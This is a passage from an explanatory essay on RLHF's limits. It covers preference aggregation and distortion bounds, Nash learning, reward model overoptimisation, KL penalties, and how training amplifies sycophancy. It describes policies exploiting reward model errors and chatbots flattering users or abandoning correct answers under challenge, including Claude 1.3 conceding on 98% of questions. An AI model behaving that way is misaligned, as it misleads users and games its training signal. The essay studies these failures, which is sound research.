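| 50 | 99% | 25 | 625 |

RLHF's worst case lies between the last two columns. Gölz and colleagues proved that it is always worse than D(k) when there are at least three answers, and that for large k it is at least about k, twice the unavoidable minimum.

The proof that no method can do better than D(k) uses a case in which comparisons can't identify the best answer. Take k = 5 and a thousand candidates. Just under a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special answer and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly against each other, since nobody prefers one to another.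 No amount of data can therefore reveal which answer is special, and any method must guess, almost certainly wrongly. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. As the majority's preference becomes milder and the minority smaller, the ratio approaches 2.53.

Any method that sees only these comparisons has the same problem, so the bound doesn't justify replacing RLHF with another way of pooling them. The population is also highly artificial. Gölz and colleagues consider the bound tolerable at realistic noise levels. For example, if people pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

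Their case against RLHF itself is stronger when a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with k. In an example with k = 5 and three answers, 97% of people value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. X beats Y in 71% of comparisons. But X beats Z only 3.2% of the time, while Y beats Z 3.6% of the time because of the 3% who value Y. If Z appears 150 times as often as X or Y, comparisons with Z largely determine the fitted scores, and Y scores higher than X. Now suppose the starting model almost never writes Z, and the penalty keeps it that way. Training moves the model from X to Y, and the average value falls from 0.19 to 0.03.

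That result requires a large mismatch between the answers raters see and the answers the model can write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match, which is closer to what happens when raters compare the model's own answers. They show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for other ways of choosing the pairs of answers.

### What Nash learning fixes

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score for each answer with a model that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another. The language model is then trained, usually by competing against versions of itself, to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If one answer beats every other head to head, and training doesn't penalise moving away from the original model, the solution is always to give that answer. Sometimes no such answer exists, because majorities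 can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each person's own ranking is consistent. The policy then mixes answers, giving each with some probability.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the Nash policy's distortion never exceeds D(k), with or without a KL penalty and whichever pairs raters see. The Nash policy must win at least half its comparisons against any rival, including the policy with the highest average value. In the Bradley-Terry model, a policy can do that only if its average value is at least 1/D(k) of its rival's. The proof of the RLHF guarantee needs two such steps, one from RLHF's winning answer to a typical candidate and another from that candidate to the best answer, so D(k) appears squared.

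Going back through the examples separates two complaints that critics of RLHF often run together. In the sourdough case, A beats B and every rewording of B, so Nash learning chooses A however many rewordings there are. In the case of X, Y and Z, it moves the model towards X, which 71% of people prefer to Y. Pooling everything into one score caused both failures. (Near-copies can still cause some trouble. Halpern and colleagues point out that Nash learning is immune to exact duplicates but not to approximate ones.)

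Nash learning doesn't help with the other examples. At k = 50, A still beats B 60% to 40%, so Nash learning chooses A every time. With the summaries, it does slightly worse than RLHF under a moderate KL penalty. This is because the medium summary beats both of the others, though only by 50.3% to 49.7%, so Nash learning without a penalty would write only medium summaries. These failures occur because the comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

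Whether they count as failures depends on the goal. Distortion measures average value, which assumes that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1. In an election we don't usually count a vote more because the voter cares more. If raters have the authority of what Steve Coyne calls a mini-legislature, A's 60% majority may entitle it to win. If they are supplying evidence about what would benefit people, as with the Pell Grant, ignoring the strength of preferences is a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe goals that favour equality. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the others, but many would think it fairer. One comparison per person can't support that judgement either, because an indifferent population and a bitterly divided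 one both split evenly.

### Fitting the same comparisons differently

Some researchers keep the single score but change how they fit it. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues fits the reward model only to put the more popular answer of each pair first, regardless of the size of the majority. It ranks answers by average value if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. In a simulation with artificial raters modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

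The A/B example is not symmetric, because on the original scale 40% of people value B at 6 above its average and 60% value it at 4 below. With only two options, the sign estimator follows the majority, so at k = 50 it chooses A, just as RLHF does. The estimator is an easy improvement where opinions are spread evenly around the average, but it does not protect a minority with a lot at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where raters' choices conflict. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which some comparisons asked for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of their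 models did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer by the bottom of its range. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which answer raters found more helpful (66% against 68%).

That is good evidence that pooling conflicting judgements causes errors and that a reward model can detect some of the conflict. But the conflict came from two sets of instructions, which the developer could have kept apart. The result is weaker evidence about people who follow the same instructions and disagree. The test also didn't include training a chatbot with the reward model.

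### Asking each person more

The lower limit on distortion assumes that each person makes one comparison, but commercial raters make many. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors made tens of thousands. Standard fitting discards the record of who made which choice, which would be very informative.

Suppose people compare A and B twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first choice. At k = 5, A wins 38% of comparisons. If everyone were alike, about 14% of people would choose A both times. In the mixed population 23% would, so the developer could tell that people differ. At k = 50 the split would be even more obvious, but nearly everyone would repeat their choice, and the repeats alone wouldn't show who felt strongly. To learn that, the developer needs to see how people trade B off against other things. Halpern and colleagues report that two different comparisons per person can be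 enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about how values depend on an answer's features. They also mention asking people to pick the best of three answers and recording how long people take to decide.

Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the method uses the fact that the same person made them. Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF and Nash learning are still subject to the limit of D(k) however many comparisons each person makes. Shirali and colleagues designed a correction to direct preference optimisation that uses pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much people differ.

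They also studied a richer kind of data, in which one person of every type judges each pair. Their method trains only on the pairs where the whole panel agrees. It seems strange to resolve disagreement by ignoring it, but the mathematics is neat. If each person i follows a Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities multiply, and

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } B)}{P(\text{all choose } A)} = e^{\,k\sum_i \left(u_i(B)-u_i(A)\right)}$$

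The exponent adds up everyone's strength of preference, which a simple vote ignores. Suppose two people on a panel of five value B at 1, three value it at 0, and all five value A at 0.1. At k = 5 the exponent is 7.5, so a unanimous panel is about 1,800 times as likely to choose B as A. But only 5% of such panels would be unanimous, and at k = 50 only about three in ten million would be. Shirali and colleagues proved that if there are more than three types of people, any loss function that learns the right policy directly from such panels must discard the disagreements. Developers can avoid discarding them by fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires training and storing several models.

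The unanimous-panel method raised agreement between the reward model and the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% in a test on a small Llama model. The test used three simulated types of rater, who differed only in the length of text they liked. The gain is useful, although ordinary fitting had already got most of the answers right.

Developers could also ask raters to show how strong their preferences are with numerical ratings, but raters who know that stronger preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate. Comparisons don't entirely remove this incentive, because voters can also gain from misreporting under Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which no one can gain by misreporting. Its main example, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, which seems an unlikely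 way for a company to train a chatbot.

### Giving different people different answers

Everything so far assumes that one policy must serve everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) drop that assumption in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method learns from one comparison per person and uses the groups a user belongs to, such as an age band or a profession. It achieves the D(k) guarantee for every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, that group's distortion approaches 1, provided the KL penalty allows the model to give that answer.

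The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They generated comparisons from some people's ratings, trained on those comparisons, and used other people's ratings to measure how much value each group got. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning gave people a better coffee on average than random choice did, but it left several groups worse off. In a similar test on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", with a language model simulating the raters, the figures were 1.07 for the group method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice.

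The method is limited by the groups it uses. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details barely help predict how an unfamiliar rater will judge a text, so giving a chatbot only a user's age and gender might help little. A company would also have to decide which groups to list, and some questions, such as who won an election, need the same answer for every group.

### Repair or replacement

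Here is how the main proposals handle the A/B example at k = 50, with no KL penalty and values on the original scale.

| Approach | What the model chooses | Average value | Does it keep a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | A | 1 | Yes |
| Nash learning | A | 1 | No |
| Sign estimator | A | 1 | Yes |
| Honest numerical ratings, averaged | B | 4 | Yes |
| Unanimous panels, with enough data | B | 4 | Optional |
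| A separate policy for each group, if the groups match people's tastes | B for 40% of people, A for the rest | 4.6 | Optional |

Casper and colleagues count only methods with a reward model as RLHF, so by their definition Nash learning replaces RLHF and most of the other proposals repair it. Whether a method is a replacement or a repair is a poor guide to whether it works. Nash learning removes the score but doesn't change the result in this example. Numerical ratings solve the problem without removing the score. The approaches that succeed all use information that anonymous comparisons leave out, such as how much people care, which choices came from the same person, or which group a user belongs to.

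The missing strength of preference therefore counts mostly as a developer's choice, since the same raters could supply more if the developer asked for it and kept it. The sensitivity to near-copies does too, because a different weighting reduces it. The extra distortion in RLHF compared with Nash learning on the same comparisons is the clearest candidate for a limit of the method, but so far the only evidence for it is worst-case proofs. Richer feedback does not settle what to do when people want incompatible things from a single answer. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to weigh those wants a social and policy question, and any training method that gives everyone the same answer requires making that choice.

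## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried RLHF with a reward model in place of the human raters. This single judge labeled every comparison with perfect consistency, so there were no raters to disagree, change their minds or outvote each other. Even so, training improved the answers for a while and then made them worse.

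### A judge that never wavers

The judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues called it the gold reward model and treated its score as an answer's true quality. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the researchers always labeled the one with the higher gold score as better, however small the difference. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

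The researchers then tried to raise the proxy score with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With each method, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

The paper includes one riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. (The best of 30,000 was a muddled sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so it is not much of a judge of riddles. That doesn't spoil the experiment, which tests only whether a proxy keeps tracking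 the standard behind its labels.)

### Finding the peak

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Simple curves described the gain in gold score, R(d):

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is a fitted coefficient, not the β that measures optimisation pressure. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

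The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The fitted coefficients appear only in graphs, so the table uses α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an illustration.

| KL divergence (d²) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 256 | 16 | −1.74 |

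On this curve, the model reaches four fifths of its best possible gain by a KL divergence of 4. The peak is also fairly flat. Whatever the coefficients, the model keeps 92% of the best gain at twice the peak's KL divergence, and none of it at 7.4 times the peak's.

### Why training finds the errors

Part of the shortfall comes from random error in the proxy score. If the score is an answer's true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answer out of a thousand probably has both high quality and an error in its favor. When quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, error accounts on average for half of that answer's lead over the average answer. True quality still rises half as fast as the proxy score, so this kind of error can't explain a decline in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training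 data.

In the flat sourdough example, raters might sensibly prefer an answer that lists three possible causes to one that lists a single cause. A reward model fitted to such choices may add points for every extra cause, because no rater ever saw a list of 70. The starting model almost never writes a list like that, so at first the mistake does little harm. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including the ones that score high by mistake. Underrating a good answer matters less, because training steers the model towards others that are often just as good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case of overrating, in which the researchers' reward model gave high scores to answers that contained apologies.

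Training can make a bad answer dominate the model's output even if it was very rare at first. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but scores 3 points higher than the rest, which all score about the same. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the bad answer makes up 2% of the model's output when the optimisation pressure β is 1, 29% when it is 2 and 89% when it is 3.

### An ideal rater and eight prompts

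Yan, Lou and colleagues argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) that even an ideal rater almost never leads to a perfect reward model. They tested this on a small problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where each prompt had one right response. An ideal rater compared each prompt's right response with two wrong ones picked at random. The reward model fitted to these 16 comparisons was far from perfect, and so was the policy trained on it.

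This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failure came from too little data and an unstable fit, and the developer could have fixed either. The rater saw only two of the seven wrong responses to each prompt, so 40 more comparisons would have covered them all. Yan and colleagues blame this thin coverage, along with disturbances in training. They also solved the miniature problem without new labels by training three more reward models from different random starting points and giving weight to whichever scored the policy lowest. The policy then learned the right response to every prompt.

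The argument is much stronger than the test. Nobody can list all the answers a chatbot might give, let alone compare them, so even an ideal rater's comparisons leave out some answers, and the reward model's scores for those are guesses.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model that training would otherwise exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this doesn't help much. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models usually performed best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The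 reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well, and the largest models were least affected.

This shows that removing the reward model as a separate component does not solve the problem, though it can't show whether a method with a different optimum would avoid it.

### When the KL penalty fails

Developers add the KL penalty partly to guard against this problem. In the gold-model experiment, it worked only as early stopping. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

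*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if extreme scoring errors are common enough. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers scores at least 1,000 points too high. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If one answer in a trillion scores a million points too high, a policy can gain the same 10 points by writing such answers once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. With such heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous score under a severe penalty without being any more useful than the starting model. If errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a policy that wrote answers scoring 1,000 points too high 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

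Real reward models seem closer to the bell curve. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best string they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and would raise the average score by about 0.02.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that a KL penalty is enough to guard against a reward model's errors when those errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. But the paper suggests that independence probably fails in practice, and length is an obvious example. Longer answers are often better up to a point, so a reward model's error about length is not independent of quality.

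### Accurate reward models and poor policies

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the better answer from pairs in a fixed collection. In the example with one bad answer in a thousand, the reward model would misrank only about one random pair in 500, but at β = 3 nearly nine in ten of the policy's answers would be bad. A low average error therefore guarantees very little about the policy's answers unless the developer also limits how far training can move the policy.

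Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is very slow when a policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can therefore produce a better policy in the same time. The best spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another.

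*RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

Well-chosen tests of a reward model better predict the quality of the policy trained with it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on one multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while scores on another, CARE, accounted for more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons and found that accuracy alone predicted policy performance poorly. A measure that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark. Developers can therefore learn a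 good deal about a reward model before training a policy with it, but not from accuracy on an arbitrarily chosen test.

### More data and larger reward models

One objection is that these errors come from small reward models and small datasets. Gao and colleagues found some support for this, since larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same data four times didn't.

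Returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but that square root by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the data or its square root fitted far worse.

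They also calculated how far a developer can safely train a model against the learned score. In their idealised model, the useful KL divergence from the starting model grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data adds at most about 0.7. Beyond that limit, moving further from the starting model brings no gain that the data can support.

Their upper bound holds for any method that uses the comparisons, with or without a reward model. That weakens the case against RLHF in particular, because a rival method limited to the same comparisons would have the same bound. But the proof assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, which is too pessimistic, since reward models are meant to generalise from one answer to another. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show how reinforcement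 learning behaves at these data sizes.

### Fresh labels and several reward models

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that raters see the odd answers it has started to write. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this process over four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a small policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

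Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, perhaps only because it provided more data. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so fresh labels help even without the extra data. Restarting the policy from its original state each time was safest, because a policy that had gone badly wrong often failed to recover.

Most of the benefit came by the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had been more optimistic, and suggested that k rounds add β d log k to the final score. By that formula, four rounds would gain four times as much as one if each stopped at its peak. This assumes α and β stay constant across rounds, but the flattening Wolf and colleagues found suggests they don't.

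Using several reward models together is cheaper than collecting new labels. Developers can average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this remedy, which doesn't require larger reward models. In the four-round simulation, combining reward models of 70 million parameters was little better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, combining them worked nearly as well as pooling all the data. However, an ensemble can only catch errors that its members don't share, and models trained on the same comparisons have many of the same gaps.

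### Stopping in time

Since the true score rises before it falls, a developer could stop training near the peak. But the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, so someone has to check the answers another way, such as by asking people to compare the model's current answers with earlier ones.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a test with human evaluators. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they rated the answers better by step 79 but much worse by step 158, although the proxy score rose throughout. Their ratings therefore rose and fell as gold-model scores do, and a developer who had consulted them at step 79 could have kept the better model. The ratings held steady when training used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. They were still rising at step 158 with the paper's own method, which discourages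 answers unlike the reward model's training data.

Because the peak is flat, a run can stop a little before or after it without losing much. By the definitions used here, the decline after the peak is mostly a developer's choice, because the same raters and reward model would give a better result with a shorter run. But one stopping point has to serve every prompt, and the riddle had already gone wrong somewhere between 10 and 100 samples. Stopping early also only reduces optimisation pressure, which, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, doesn't fix an unreliable reward signal.

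A developer who stops training still gives up some possible gain. Ideal raters would not remove this loss, since the gold model's labels were already consistent, so it counts as a limit of the method. Its size depends on the data, the reward model and the number of rounds, all of which the developer chooses. The 2022 curves therefore don't prove that RLHF must end in bad answers, but better raters shouldn't be expected to eliminate the pattern they show.

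### What noisy labels add

Real raters are less consistent than a gold model. Random mistakes mainly make the dataset act like a smaller one. When 30% of labels are flipped at random, a developer needs about six times as many comparisons to measure a near-even preference equally well. If each doubling of the data adds at most 0.7 to the safe KL divergence, cutting the effective dataset to a sixth would lower it by up to about 1.8.

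Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels by drawing each label at random using the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The best gain still grew very slowly with more data, though the fit was a little looser. This noise was relatively mild because it occurred most often where two answers were nearly equal.

Flipping labels regardless of how close the answers are can do more damage. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, adding 15% label noise lowered the gold score for every training method tested. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped labels at random in a carefully curated dataset and tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark. Accuracy fell from 84% with the original labels to 69% when 20% were flipped and 61% when 40% were flipped. They also report that noisy preferences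 made the policies trained afterwards substantially worse.

The same researchers improved their policies by training the reward model on only the half of the original data that it could fit most consistently. On prompts about harm, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy won 64% of comparisons, against 40% for a policy based on all the data. Like the filters for inconsistent raters, this filter may discard minority views along with careless labels.

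Human mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), they cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, where the reward model already has the least information. A developer who decides when to stop training by looking at average quality could easily miss a decline limited to those prompts.

Mistakes that raters share, such as rewarding a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, are worse still. Every reward model in an ensemble would learn the same mistake, and fresh labels would reinforce it. The gold-model experiments can't measure this damage because they define the labels as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and describe the gap between what raters choose and what people want as a second source of overoptimisation. Human checks during training wouldn't reliably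 reveal the damage either if the checkers were impressed by the same tone.

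## Why models trained on approval come to agree with users

Errors that raters share are hard to detect, and one of the most widely shared may be a preference for answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It can be blamed on the raters, because people enjoy being told they are right, or on the method, because a mild liking for agreement would do little harm if training didn't turn it into a habit. There is evidence for both explanations, and researchers have traced in unusual detail how the raters' preference becomes the model's habit.

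### Early evidence

In 2022 a team led by Ethan Perez gave RLHF-trained models multiple-choice questions in which the user first stated a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view, and the team suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in more realistic conversations with five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

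The researchers then examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the preference for agreement was mild, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

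Training on such data had mixed effects. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to repeat the poem mistake and give biased feedback more often.

Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave way to asserted wrong answers at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. RLHF can still reduce or increase sycophancy.

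### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which of the two will happen. One of their prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the user thinks so but isn't sure. Some of the model's possible answers agree with this false belief and the others correct it. Let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing. Since training ideally weights an answer with score r by e^(βr), the chance of agreeing at optimisation pressure β becomes

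$$P_\beta(\text{agree}) = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. The table shows the effect on a model that agreed 30% of the time before training.

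| β | Agreeing scores 1 higher | Equal scores | Agreeing scores 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 30% | 21% |
| 1 | 54% | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 30% | 5% |

If the reward scores agreement and correction equally, further optimisation doesn't change how often the model agrees with users. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, whether towards agreement or correction.

Scores usually vary within each group, and then whether agreement rises or falls can depend on the pressure. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of the corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are superb, score 4. Corrections average only 0.2, so agreement rises at first, from 30% to 35% at β = 0.5. At higher pressure the superb corrections outweigh the other answers, and agreement falls to 24% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 2. A few superb agreeing answers could just as easily push agreement up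 instead.

When pressure is low, only the average scores matter. The change in agreement is then roughly

$$\beta \; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

The factor p(1−p) is largest when the model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification effectively disappears when a model is confident enough to resist the user from the start, but this holds only at low pressure. With the same 1-point gap, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time agrees 3% at β = 1 but 60% at β = 5.

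### Where the reward gap comes from

Under the Bradley-Terry model, with unlimited data, the gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer when they compare the two. A gap of 1 means that they choose it 73% of the time, if every such pair is alike. A preference of the size Sharma and colleagues found, 56% at most, gives a gap of only 0.24. That gap would raise agreement from 30% to 35% at β = 1 but to 83% at β = 10, so even a mild preference among raters can greatly increase agreement when a developer trains hard.

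Because the gap is an average of log-odds, agreement can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap. If raters mildly prefer agreement in most pairs but overwhelmingly reject it in a few, those few can outweigh the rest. The result also holds under some misfit between the Bradley-Terry model and real choices. If all the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a preference for agreement of about 56% is enough to guarantee a positive gap.

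Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy must come from the reward, and that it reflects what raters prefer rather than a failure of reward modelling. The first conclusion is sound, but the second assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern, whereas real reward models learn shortcuts. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that when many users in the data make correct claims, raters reward agreement for good reasons, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general.

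Even raters who always choose the accurate answer could produce a model that agrees with users' false beliefs. Suppose users are right in three quarters of the prompts. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 75% of the comparisons. A reward model that couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones would score agreement about 1.10 higher than disagreement, the same gap as in the sourdough vote, whether or not the user was right. After training against that reward model at β = 1, a model that had agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time would agree with them 56% of the time. The effect would be smaller in practice because real reward models recognise many false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the mix of claims and reweighting it before training, which a developer can do with the same raters.

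### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues compared how three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored answers written to agree with the user and answers written to be accurate. In each prompt, a user either suggested an answer or challenged one the assistant had given. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar for reward models from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

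That is a lot of prompts on which training would push the model away from the truth, though on most prompts it would push towards it. The figure is also uncertain. An instruction to support the user probably produces a warmer, more assured style, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone, so some of the gap may reflect style. One prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't clearly a false belief.

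To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the team sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model write answers without any special instruction, and used the reward model to pick the best of n. As n grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. Some match was likely because the same reward model was used to make the prediction and to pick the answers. But the prediction was based on answers another model had written under special instructions, and it still held for answers written without them.

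A public model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more than the version it started from. This result fits the theory but can't show that a reward gap caused the increase. None of these tests recorded raters' choices, so only the proof supports the claim that those choices produce the reward gap.

### How much people like agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people like agreement. It reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse or to criticise what they had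 done.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, or about half a point to nearly a full point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Yet the replies they rated higher made them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

This is strong evidence of a preference, but only a rough guide to how large that preference is in RLHF. Each participant saw one kind of reply, whereas RLHF raters usually choose between two replies. The study also compared approving replies with openly disapproving ones, because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

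Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user is much weaker in ordinary preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. In some pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally.

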